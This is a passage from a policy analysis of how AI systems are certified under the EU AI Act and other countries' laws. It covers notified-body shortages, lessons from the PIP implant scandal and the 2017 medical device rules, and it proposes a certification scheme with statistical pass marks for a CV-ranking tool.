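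In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2025), the association Team-NB expected its members, who had been assessing medical software with AI for years, to learn the new requirements smoothly. It was more worried that late national laws would probably leave too few notified bodies when the duties started. It added that assessors need independent, well-documented data for their own tests and secure, lawful access to the manufacturer's data.

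By October 2025, the association was telling the Commission that a shortage could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). It feared that very detailed rules on qualifications would force its members to hire many more specialists. It asked officials to build on existing designations and to consider compensating notified bodies for their higher costs. Its members would benefit from both measures, so it is not neutral, but it was right about the national laws.

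When lawmakers postponed the duties for AI in products to August 2028, Team-NB objected that one more year did not make up for the almost two years that had gone largely unused. If designation starts in early 2027, about a year and a half will remain to designate the bodies and then assess the products.

The last reform of medical device law gives some idea of how long designation takes, which the association did not estimate. Certifiers could apply for designation under the 2017 regulation from 26 November 2017. The British arm of BSI was the first to be designated, in January 2019, about 14 months later, and many others waited much longer.

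### One application and a temporary power

The July 2026 amendment contains two measures that should help. The first lets a certifier that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law submit one application and go through one combined assessment. Existing notified bodies can use this procedure too, and the authority can reuse documents from their earlier designation. A body that already covers several product laws, such as those on lifts and toys, needs to apply only once under the AI Act. But the combined procedure is available only if the product law provides for one.

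The second measure lets existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they already cover before they are designated under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked their independence, competence and staffing under the product law. According to Recital 18 of the amendment, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, or until 27 January 2028. Article 43(3) contains no end date and only requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

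If the power does end in January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, it would help a manufacturer that wants an early assessment but not one that needs a certificate in August. A notified body that applied on the last possible day and waited 14 months would be designated in late March 2029, almost eight months after the duties began. With the same wait, it would have to apply by early June 2027 to be ready on time, and it would still have to stop assessing AI for the first half of 2028.

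If the power instead continues for bodies that apply in time, most of this problem disappears. That reading makes more practical sense, and an article carries more legal weight than a recital. The Commission should still confirm it, because manufacturers cannot plan product launches on an interpretation that is only plausible.

Neither reading helps the provider of the stadium software, because no product law covers the software and the duties that apply to it begin on 2 December 2027. If a certifier applied in February 2027 and waited 14 months, it could not start work until April 2028, and for at least four months the provider could not lawfully launch a new system. The provider could avoid the wait only if the Commission had cited a full set of standards by then, which would allow the provider to assess the software itself.

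### The shortage after the 2017 medical device regulation

Medical device rules have already changed faster than assessors could adapt. The 2017 regulation required every notified body to obtain a new designation and manufacturers to replace their old certificates. More than 50 bodies had worked under the previous law, but only about 20 had the new designation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic.

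By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. Almost 23,000 certificates under the old law were still valid that year, and most were due to expire by May 2024. The number of notified bodies had risen to 36 by early 2023, but that was too late to clear the backlog. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

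The extension kept devices available to hospitals, but it also left thousands of products on sale for years without an assessment against the stricter rules. Notified bodies were only partly to blame for the backlog, since many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. Team-NB expects incomplete applications under the AI Act too, because providers do not yet know exactly what assessors will require.

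### The PIP breast implants

The EU had tightened its rules partly because of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, which approved PIP's quality system and later the design of its implants. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

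TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, later told police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

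The auditors had not tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In a German patient's case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make unannounced visits, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

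More notified bodies would not have protected these women, because PIP already had one. A shortage of assessors delays products or leaves them unassessed, and everyone involved can see the backlog. But an assessor who checks too little can give a dangerous product a valid certificate, and the mistake may go unnoticed for a decade.

Improving the quality of assessors can reduce capacity, and expanding capacity can lower quality. After the PIP scandal, authorities inspected notified bodies more strictly, and the number designated under the old law fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. This probably removed some poor assessors, but it also reduced capacity shortly before the 2017 regulation increased demand. Authorities now under pressure to designate AI assessors quickly could approve poor ones.

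Notified bodies for medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but no unannounced ones, so the stadium software would face weaker checks than a tumour-detection tool. A surprise visit may reveal less about software than about implants, because there are no raw materials to inspect. The assessor would learn more by obtaining the version a stadium uses and comparing it with the one the provider submitted.

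### Who pays the assessor

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees, as EU product law allows. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors that have contracts with the providers they assess. The Act bans assessors from selling advice to these providers, but this does not remove the conflict of interest.

The best evidence on a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

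The reform changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. It also cost money, because honest measurements took more work than the cheap audits they replaced. The reform may transfer better to the stadium software than to the CV tool, because a second auditor can check a count of false matches much like a pollution reading.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment applies part of this idea to a small group of high-risk systems, including some whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of these systems. The Commission must pass the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the task if it does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body no longer has to please the provider as a customer. The drawbacks are that the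 provider can't look for a cheaper or more specialised assessor, and the Commission needs staff to supervise the work.

Other remedies would be difficult during a shortage of assessors. Rules could require providers to change assessors every few years so that none became too comfortable with a provider, but there would have to be several to choose from, and each new one would need time to learn the product. Making certifiers liable to people harmed by products they approved would give them a strong reason to assess products more carefully. It would also raise their insurance costs and fees, and could discourage new certifiers from applying. A laboratory funded by taxpayers would not depend on fees, but it would compete with industry for the same engineers.

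### Can regulators question a certificate?

A regulator that doubts a certificate needs staff who can check whether the assessor evaluated the system properly. For the stadium's facial recognition software, they would have to understand the test, judge whether the faces used in it resembled a football crowd under floodlights, and perhaps repeat it. A lawyer who knows the AI Act well could confirm that the certificate is valid and still miss problems with the test. New York City's regulator missed most of the potential problems that the State Comptroller's staff identified, although the city's bias audits involve much simpler calculations.

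Little public information exists on how many such specialists Europe's authorities employ, but the available reports are not encouraging. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that limited capacity and differing national structures were making enforcement difficult, and that officials saw no quick solution. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement. The AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and because that unit mainly deals with general-purpose models, the figure overstates how many people could review a certificate for face identification.

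Bayern Innovativ's *Federal Network Agency to become AI watchdog* describes an early draft of the German law, which budgeted about €3 million once for IT systems and €6.3 million a year for running costs, including a test environment for companies and a digital register. Fees and fines would go to the federal budget, so the extra posts would depend on general public funding. The regulator would have no financial reason to impose fines, but it also couldn't use the income from a busy year to hire more staff.

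How a country organises supervision affects how much work its specialists can cover. Ireland has given the work to 15 existing bodies, and a draft Dutch law proposes ten. These authorities know their own sectors, which helps them judge what an error would do to a patient or a borrower. But if each of Ireland's 15 bodies hired two people who could test AI, the country would need 30 specialists, some of whom would have little to do. A shared testing team would probably be cheaper and would test more systems.

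Cyprus has made one commissioner responsible for both designating notified bodies and supervising the market. This saves staff in a small country, but an official who finds a bad certificate may have to report that their own office approved an unfit assessor.

Regulators with few testers will probably wait for complaints or accidents. This eventually exposed the faulty PIP breast implants, because surgeons saw the ruptures. A fan wrongly flagged by the stadium software may also complain, but a single complaint does not reveal the software's error rate.

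Even a small team could check notified bodies' work by retesting certified systems at random. Suppose notified bodies have certified 200 systems, 20 of the certificates are unsound, and a regulator can retest ten systems a year. Each system would have only a 5 per cent chance of being retested in a given year, but the regulator would have about a two in three chance of selecting at least one with an unsound certificate. The regulator could then look more closely at the notified body that issued it.

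## How new AI laws outside the European Union handle the gap

The EU plans to give its regulators harmonised standards and notified bodies, though both are late. South Korea and Vietnam brought AI laws into force in 2026 with less of either. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and Brazil has only a bill. None of the four sets a minimum score for the CV-ranking tool, so much depends on who must assess a system in the meantime and what the authorities are allowed to do about a bad one.

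| | South Korea | Vietnam | Brazil | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Act and Enforcement Decree in force since January | Law, decree and high-risk list in force; deadlines for listed systems fall in 2027 | Senate passed the bill in 2024; not in force | 2024 law repealed; replacement due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes the technical criteria? | The science ministry and standards bodies, mostly as guidance | The government and the science ministry | The data protection authority and sector regulators, once there is a law | The attorney general, for notices, human review and scope only |
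| Who assesses a system? | The provider; certification is voluntary | An outside body for some listed systems; for the others, the provider may do it | The developer or deployer, through an impact assessment | Nobody before use |
| Who checks the assessor? | The Act creates no special check | State authorities, periodically | Left to later rules | Nobody, since the law creates no assessors |
| What can the regulator do before criteria exist? | Demand documents, inspect and order corrections | Inspect, demand reclassification, suspend or recall | Use data protection law, including audits for discrimination | From January, act on missing notices, records and reviews |

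### South Korea: certification that providers should try to obtain

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Most of the duties concern "high-impact AI", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) explains. This category is close to the EU's high-risk one and includes judgements that significantly affect people's rights, such as in hiring and loan screening. It also includes the assessment of school pupils, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

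The Act encourages certification without requiring it. *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis from the Brussels trade policy institute ECIPE, reports that providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". It also reports that users should prefer tested and certified systems but may use others, although the Act itself addresses this preference to public bodies. A duty to endeavour is hard to breach, because the CV tool's provider could show an inspector that it had asked a certifier for a price and explain that the price was too high.

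Public purchasing may have more effect, because providers that want government customers have a commercial reason to get certified. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, already offered a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI before the Act applied. But a certificate is only as informative as its criteria. The Korea Legislation Research Institute, which translates Korean laws, lists an article of the Act on AI ethics principles and another on support for verification and certification. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the principles are meant to support certification and companies' self-assessments. A certifier can build a questionnaire from ethics principles, but it must still choose which measure of fairness to use.

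South Korea's science ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a breach. A provider that neglects its duties for high-impact systems can be fined only if it then disobeys such an order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. In November 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that the government planned to suspend fines for at least a year and to help companies pay for testing, certification and impact assessments. If the government has kept to this plan, it cannot impose the first fines before late January 2027. The subsidies could do more than the fines to close the gap, because they would give certifiers paying customers while the criteria are still developing.

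### Vietnam: compulsory assessment before the method is settled

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 March 2026, goes further than South Korea's law by requiring conformity assessment before a high-risk system is put into service. The system must be assessed again after significant changes. The Prime Minister decides which high-risk systems need certification by a registered or recognised body. For the others, the provider may assess its own system or hire such a body.

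The assessor has to confirm that the system meets Article 14 of the law, which is as open-ended as the AI Act. The article requires, for example, good-quality data "within technical capabilities" and a design that allows human supervision. The assessment must also follow technical standards where they exist, but it is required even where there are none.

Vietnam's Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May, added procedures for providers. According to the law firm VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), the provider classifies the system, prepares technical documentation, carries out or commissions the assessment, and publishes the result on a national portal. The firm also warned in May that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to do assessments. In June, *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins,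 reported that guidance on assessment methods was still pending and that the portal had not opened.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) explains that Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists 46 kinds of high-risk system and assigns each an assessment route. Thirty-one concern transport, such as autonomous driving and air traffic management, and the rest are in ethnic and religious affairs, education, healthcare, banking and the courts. Hiring is not on the list, so a Vietnamese employer could use the CV tool without any conformity assessment.

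Companies can tell more easily from a closed list than from New York City's definition whether the law covers them. But several entries on the list depend on whether a person takes part. Credit scoring with automated lending decisions is high-risk only if no credit officer gives "independent approval". A surgical robot is high-risk if it can treat a patient without staff confirming each relevant change of settings. A bank could therefore avoid the high-risk category by having an officer approve every loan decision, even if the officer has only a minute for each and never disagrees. The regulator could argue that such approval is not independent, but the published descriptions include no test for independence.

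No deadline for a listed system has passed yet. Systems operating before 15 August have until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and until 1 March 2027 in other sectors. Systems launched in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027. According to Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026), regulators can still suspend an existing system in the meantime if they detect a substantial risk of damage.

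The Vietnamese authorities have other powers that do not depend on standards. They inspect high-risk systems periodically and can demand logs, technical files and training data. They can also require a provider to reclassify a system it has described dishonestly, and request a recall after a serious incident. These powers are enough to stop a traffic system that causes collisions. A credit-scoring model that rejects somewhat too many reliable borrowers is harder to deal with, because nobody has set a limit for such errors.

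The law also has two partial substitutes for a settled test, one of which is liability. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules for managing and using it, the deployer must still compensate the victim, unless the damage was due to force majeure or entirely to the victim's own intentional fault. A court can therefore award compensation without deciding whether the data were good enough. This helps a patient injured by a robot much more than a rejected borrower, who would have to show that she would have received the loan with a better model.

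The other substitute is a supervised trial, often called a regulatory sandbox. The authorities may use its results to recognise that a system conforms. A three-month trial in a hospital, for example, could reveal faults that don't appear in the documents. But until the government publishes assessment methods, officials have to decide case by case what counts as success, so trials of similar products could have different outcomes.

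### Brazil's bill and the law it would add to

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version would treat recruitment software as high-risk and require an algorithmic impact assessment, in which a developer or deployer describes a system's risks and what it has done about them. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the sector regulators, and fines could reach 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover per violation.

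An impact assessment is weaker evidence than a conformity assessment, because its author does not have to compare the system with a fixed requirement. The CV tool's provider could complete one by describing the gap between qualified men and women and promising to monitor it. ANPD could later issue rules with measures and thresholds, but it would have to make the same choices as the European committee.

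Brazil's 2018 data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. If a company withholds information as a trade secret, the country's data protection authority, ANPD, may audit the processing for discrimination. The law does not require a person to carry out the review, so an employer could answer a complaint by running the software again. It also sets no method for measuring discrimination.

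### Colorado replaced its law before it applied

In May 2024, Colorado adopted one of the first comprehensive US state laws on high-risk AI. The start date later moved from February to 30 June 2026, and the law faced a challenge in federal court, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the governor signed a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the duty to conduct impact assessments.

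The replacement for the Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and public services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a pending challenge by the company x.AI could delay the new law.

The law covers a tool whose output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. This definition is broader than New York City's because it would cover the CV tool even if an interview counted for slightly more than the tool's score.

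An employer that uses the tool must tell applicants so, and must explain the tool's role within 30 days of a rejection. Rejected applicants can have wrong personal data corrected, but not scores or predictions. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority and access to the main evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

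That last condition concerns what the reviewer does, not only her job description, and it is the hardest to check. If a reviewer upholds 98 of 100 rejections, she may be deferring to the tool, or the tool may have been right 98 times. The attorney general could tell the difference by giving reviewers cases with known errors, but the law does not require such a test. By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules on reviews and on notices after a rejection, and may issue "objective indicators" of when a tool materially influences a decision. Neither the rules nor the indicators have to include a measure of accuracy or fairness.

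The documentation duty has a similar weakness. A developer must tell employers about the tool's *known* limitations. If it has never compared the tool's results for qualified men and qualified women, it has no known gap to disclose, whereas a competitor that ran the comparison and found a gap must disclose it. The EU avoids this problem by requiring technical documentation to include accuracy figures for particular groups.

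Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general considers a correction possible. For the first budget year the legislature gave the department $46,190, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. One person working those hours can check whether employers have posted notices, but would struggle to test hiring software. Rejected applicants can still sue under the state's discrimination law, and compliance with the new act is not a defense for employers.

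### Following a general framework as a legal defence

Colorado's 2024 law had offered such a defence. A company could escape liability by proving that it had found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The law named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Separately, courts would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the law's own duties, unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

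The repeal removed the defence, but Texas has a similar one in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. A company can avoid liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. The Texas law forbids only intentional discrimination, so the CV tool's provider might not need the defence.

The NIST framework organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company assigns responsibility, identifies who could be harmed, chooses measures, records the results and decides what to do about them. It also decides for itself how much risk to tolerate. The CV tool's provider could follow the framework fully by choosing the impact ratio, explaining why and recording 0.83 every month. A competitor could also follow it fully by measuring qualified applicants, recording 0.70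 and deciding to stop sales.

A regulator who accepts the defence can therefore conclude that the company looked for problems in an organised way and, under Colorado's version, corrected the one at issue, but not that the tool is accurate or fair. The presumption of conformity in EU law can support a stronger conclusion, because a harmonised standard may contain a test that an authority can repeat on the product. However, EN 18286 has no such test for accuracy.

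The defence still has some merit, because without it a provider that searches for discrimination creates evidence against itself and may prefer not to search. Colorado's version rewarded companies for finding and fixing faults. It would have worked best if courts had asked for proof of the correction, such as test results from before and after, and spent less time on the company's policies.

### Voluntary testing in Singapore and assurance in the United Kingdom

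Singapore offers companies a testing toolkit, AI Verify, instead of a legal defence. The government released it in 2022 and made the software open source a year later. A company answers questions about its procedures and tests its own system for fairness, robustness and explainability. The toolkit includes several fairness measures and helps the company choose among them. The company gets a report with no pass or fail grade. The developers say that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and cannot guarantee that a tested system is free of bias.

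A test report on the CV tool could give a regulator a figure calculated by known software, which is more than a framework provides. With the same data and the same version of the tool, the regulator could repeat the calculation and catch a false result. But the provider chose the data and the measure, and could have run the tests five times and shown customers the best report. Because testing is voluntary, the providers with the worst tools are the least likely to publish anything.

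In 2025, Singapore tried external testing by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. One lesson was that suitable test data seldom exist at the start, so testers have to create them for each use. Such tests may suit a particular hospital or bank better than a general benchmark, but their results are hard to compare.

The United Kingdom wants to develop its AI assurance industry before accrediting the companies in it. These companies evaluate AI systems and report how far people can trust them, and a 2024 government study counted 524 of them. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered it too early for accreditation, partly because the standards assurers would work to are immature. It preferred to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the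 skills assurers need, and work on what information they should get from the companies whose systems they evaluate. Professional certification for individuals could follow.

Training people first makes sense because it takes years and their skills will be useful under any later standard. If the plan succeeds, a regulator will know that a competent person examined the CV tool, but not whether another competent person would have reached the same verdict.

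### Countries that import standards and certificates

Singapore and the United Kingdom can experiment because they have testing companies, of which Vietnam has fewer. In *Cơ chế đánh giá sự phù hợp đối với hệ thống AI*, a March 2026 article on what Vietnam can learn from the EU, Đào, Nguyễn and colleagues found no quantified criteria for assessing high-risk systems, no national set of technical standards for AI, and limited expertise among independent assessors. They recommend quickly turning ISO/IEC 42001 into a Vietnamese standard. They expect this to help companies explain their procedures to inspectors and export to Europe and the United States.

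Adopting a foreign standard saves a small country years of committee work, and World Trade Organization rules already encourage members to base technical regulations on international standards. But the country also adopts the standard's gaps. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, contains no test for a bank's credit-scoring model. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 also has limits as an export strategy, because the European Commission has rejected it as a basis for the AI Act's quality management duty.

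A country can also recognise certificates from abroad. Vietnam's law encourages mutual recognition, in which two countries accept each other's assessment results, though Đào and colleagues found no guidance on how to do it. The AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. However, European providers of hiring software assess their own tools, so a Brazilian regulator would have only the provider's self-assessment to recognise.

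Face identification software may have a genuine certificate based on tests with people from different populations than those it will be used on. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false match rates often differed between populations by a factor of ten or more. Many algorithms did worst on people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and best on Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data explain part of the difference. The best algorithms have improved since then, but a buyer cannot assume that every product has.

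A 2023 Brazilian law requires biometric identification of spectators at sports venues that hold more than 20,000 people, but the AI bill that would regulate such systems is not in force. In April 2024, police in the state of Sergipe led a young black man out of a football final after face recognition wrongly identified him as a wanted person. The mistake came to light through a local spectator, and the state suspended its use of the technology.

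Language creates a similar risk. In late 2024, Singapore's media development authority had people from nine Asian countries, including Vietnam and South Korea, look for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four language models. The participants found stereotypes both in English and in their own languages. Vietnam's list of high-risk systems includes software that ranks pupils, some of whom speak Hmong or Khmer at home. The law promises public support for language models in minority languages, but it does not explicitly require an assessor to test ranking software on pupils who speak those languages.

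A country with few laboratories could accept foreign evidence on matters that do not depend on the population, such as logging or the provider's update procedures, and repeat only the tests whose results do. Some of these tests need few resources. If a European certificate gives a rate of one false match per 10,000 spectators, a crowd of 40,000 should produce about four. A Brazilian regulator could have the operator run the software at a single game, with nobody acting on the alerts, and check each alert by hand. Forty false alerts would show that the certified rate did not hold for that crowd.

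Testing the CV tool takes more work, because somebody has to decide which applicants are qualified. Suppose Brazilian recruiters grade 400 local CVs at ten minutes each, which takes about 67 hours, and judge 200 applicants qualified. If the tool finds only 60 of them, or 30 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 36 per cent, well below the 44 per cent that the provider measured in Europe. The regulator could then refuse to rely on the European figure, but it would still need its own rule for deciding whether 30 per cent is too low.

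## What a working certification scheme would need

A certification scheme would give the Brazilian regulator a rule for deciding whether 30 per cent is too low. Such a scheme sets what assessors examine, which tests they use, who may do the work and when a certificate ends. The EU has no such scheme for hiring software, but most of the parts already exist. For the CV tool, they could fit together as follows.

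### The use, the applicants and the pass marks

A certificate would need to cover a specific use, because "hiring software" would be too broad a category to test. The CV tool's certificate could cover the ranking of German-language CVs for office jobs in Germany, where the employer interviews between 20 and 35 per cent of applicants. An employer that used the tool to recruit nurses, or to pick one applicant in a hundred, could not rely on the certificate.

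The length of the shortlist limits the share of qualified applicants that any tool can find. In the running example, the CV tool selected 280 of 1,000 applicants, and 500 of the 1,000 were qualified. A perfect tool would have found 56 per cent of the qualified applicants, and a random draw about 28 per cent. The CV tool's 44 per cent is therefore better than it first looks, and no tool could meet a minimum of 60 per cent.

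A more sensible pass mark is the performance of the people whose work the tool replaces, because an employer's decision to buy software should not leave qualified applicants worse off. Experienced recruiters could read the same 1,000 CVs at their normal speed and choose 280. If they found 210 qualified applicants, the tool, which found 220, would pass.

Recruiters may favour men, so the scheme needs a separate pass mark for fairness. It could require the tool to select qualified women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for qualified men, which the CV tool would fail with a ratio of 0.70. The assessor could also have to publish the ratio for all applicants, with no minimum set. This gives priority to qualified people whom the tool wrongly rejects, because they suffer the most obvious harm. The 80 per cent figure comes from the four-fifths rule, which covers overall selection rates, so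 applying it to qualified applicants alone would need its own justification.

Requiring both marks also prevents the provider from meeting one by failing the other. The provider could raise the ratio to 0.80 by making the tool reject 19 of the 150 qualified men it now selects and give their places to unqualified men. But the tool would then select only 201 qualified applicants, fewer than the recruiters did.

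*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions. They could define how to measure the ratio and let a public authority set the minimum. The authority would consult employers and applicants and publish its reasons.

Both marks depend on knowing who is qualified. Two recruiters could independently grade each CV against the job's written requirements, without seeing names or photographs, and a third could settle disagreements. The assessor should report how often the first two disagreed. If they disagreed about one in three CVs, a small difference between the tool and the recruiters would mean little.

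### Unseen test data and the number of cases

The provider must not see the test CVs in advance, because it could then adjust the tool to rank those particular people correctly. The assessor should collect recent CVs from employers that supplied no training data, make sure it may lawfully use them, and give the provider only the results.

Suppose the scheme also requires robustness, so that changing only the layout of a CV moves fewer than 1 per cent of applicants across the cut-off for an interview. Each test case is one person's CV in two layouts, and the tool fails the case if the outcome changes.

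If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the tool would pass each case with probability 0.99, and would pass n independent cases in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The assessor therefore needs 299 cases without a failure, because the probability is 0.0495 with 299 cases but slightly above 0.05 with 298.

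Even a tool with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would fail this test about one time in four. Allowing one failure in 473 cases gives the same confidence and would let that tool pass 92 per cent of the time. The assessor has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because adding cases after a failure would make it easier for bad tools to pass.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A tool with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-case test on a single attempt, but about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten, even with fresh CVs each time. The scheme should limit the number of attempts and publish the failed ones.

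The cases must also be independent. If the tool's failures depend mainly on the person, printing 30 people's CVs in ten pairs of layouts each produces 300 cases but is little better than testing 30 people. With 30 independent cases and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent. A sample of 299 cases supports a conclusion only about applicants as a whole. To show the same for women and men separately, the assessor needs 299 cases from each group.

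The fairness mark needs a test with more people. To pass, a provider should show with 95 per cent confidence that the ratio of the tool's selection rates for qualified women and qualified men is above 0.80. If the tool selects half of each group, a test with about 250 qualified women and 250 qualified men has an 80 per cent chance of showing this. If it selects 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women, the test needs about 1,000 of each for the same chance. Providers whose tools are only slightly above 0.80 would have to pay for a larger test or improve the tool.

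### How new applicants and updates undermine a result

The 299 cases are evidence about one version of the tool and one population of applicants. Suppose the tool fails the layout test for 0.2 per cent of ordinary CVs but 4 per cent of CVs with career breaks. If 5 per cent of the test CVs show a break, the overall failure rate is 0.39 per cent, well within the limit. An employer that runs a programme for people returning to work might find career breaks in 40 per cent of the CVs it receives. For that employer, the same tool would have a failure rate of 1.72 per cent.

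Applicants can also learn from online advice which phrases the tool rewards. As more people use those phrases, they will stop distinguishing good candidates.

An updated tool may rank most people better and still fail on CVs that the old version handled correctly, so the earlier 299 successes no longer set any limit on its failure rate. If the tool relies on another company's language model, that company may update the model even when the provider's own code stays the same. The provider should therefore pay for access to a fixed version of the model, or at least require notice before each change.

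### Recruiters, the organisation and the assessors

Because recruiters act on the ranking, the scheme also needs to test whether human reviewers catch planted errors, both on the provider's interface and at the employer's normal workload.

EN 18286 already provides a basis for examining the organisation. Auditors should also check that employers use the version the assessor tested, by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, and make sure that somebody can still repair the tool. When Autischer and colleagues first tried to certify the emotion recognition software, they could only list its faults because nobody was developing it any more.

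Assessing the CV tool takes a team that knows statistics, machine learning, recruitment and discrimination law. Few people can learn this combination on a course. For its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government studied auditors' skills with the Alan Turing Institute and found that companies train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. A year later, the consortium meant to make AI assurance a profession was still working on a skills framework and a code of ethics, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

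Qualifications don't show that a team can find faults, so the scheme could send every assessor the same tool with known faults and compare their reports. Testing laboratories already do this and call it proficiency testing. If one of the faults were a gap in the tool's results for qualified men and women, an assessor that missed it would have to retrain before issuing certificates.

### Publication, monitoring and withdrawal

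The assessor should publish a summary that applicants can find and understand. The summary would give the tool's version, the jobs and languages covered, the results with their margins of error, the number of people with missing data, any failed attempts and the expiry date. Companies will want to keep some of this secret. A California law of September 2026, SB 813, lets AI verifiers redact trade secrets from their annual reports to the state, but they must describe what they removed and why (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A scheme for hiring tools could adopt that rule but forbid redacting the pass marks and results.

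Once the tool is in use, employers would have to grade some of the rejected CVs, because they have no other results for those applicants. If each of the provider's 200 customers graded five a quarter, the provider would receive 1,000 grades, and each employer would spend about 50 minutes grading. Combined with grades for the selected applicants, these would show whether the gap between qualified men and women was growing.

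The tool should undergo a full retest if the provider replaces the model or extends the tool to new occupations or languages, if the mix of applicants changes by more than a set amount, or if the employers' grades suggest a ratio below 0.80. For minor updates, the assessor could run the new version on its stored CVs, which is cheap because recruiters have already graded them. But a provider that learns its exact score each time can gradually adapt the tool to those CVs, so the assessor should report only a pass or a fail and replace some of the CVs every year.

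If the tool failed a retest, the assessor would suspend the certificate, notify employers and set a deadline for correction. It would withdraw the certificate if the provider missed the deadline, refused access or lied about the version on sale. The scheme also needs a similar rule for assessors. California's new law lists reasons to suspend or remove a verifier, including conflicts of interest, missing records, security lapses and false statements in audit reports. If an assessor loses its status, a different assessor should recheck the certificates the first one issued.

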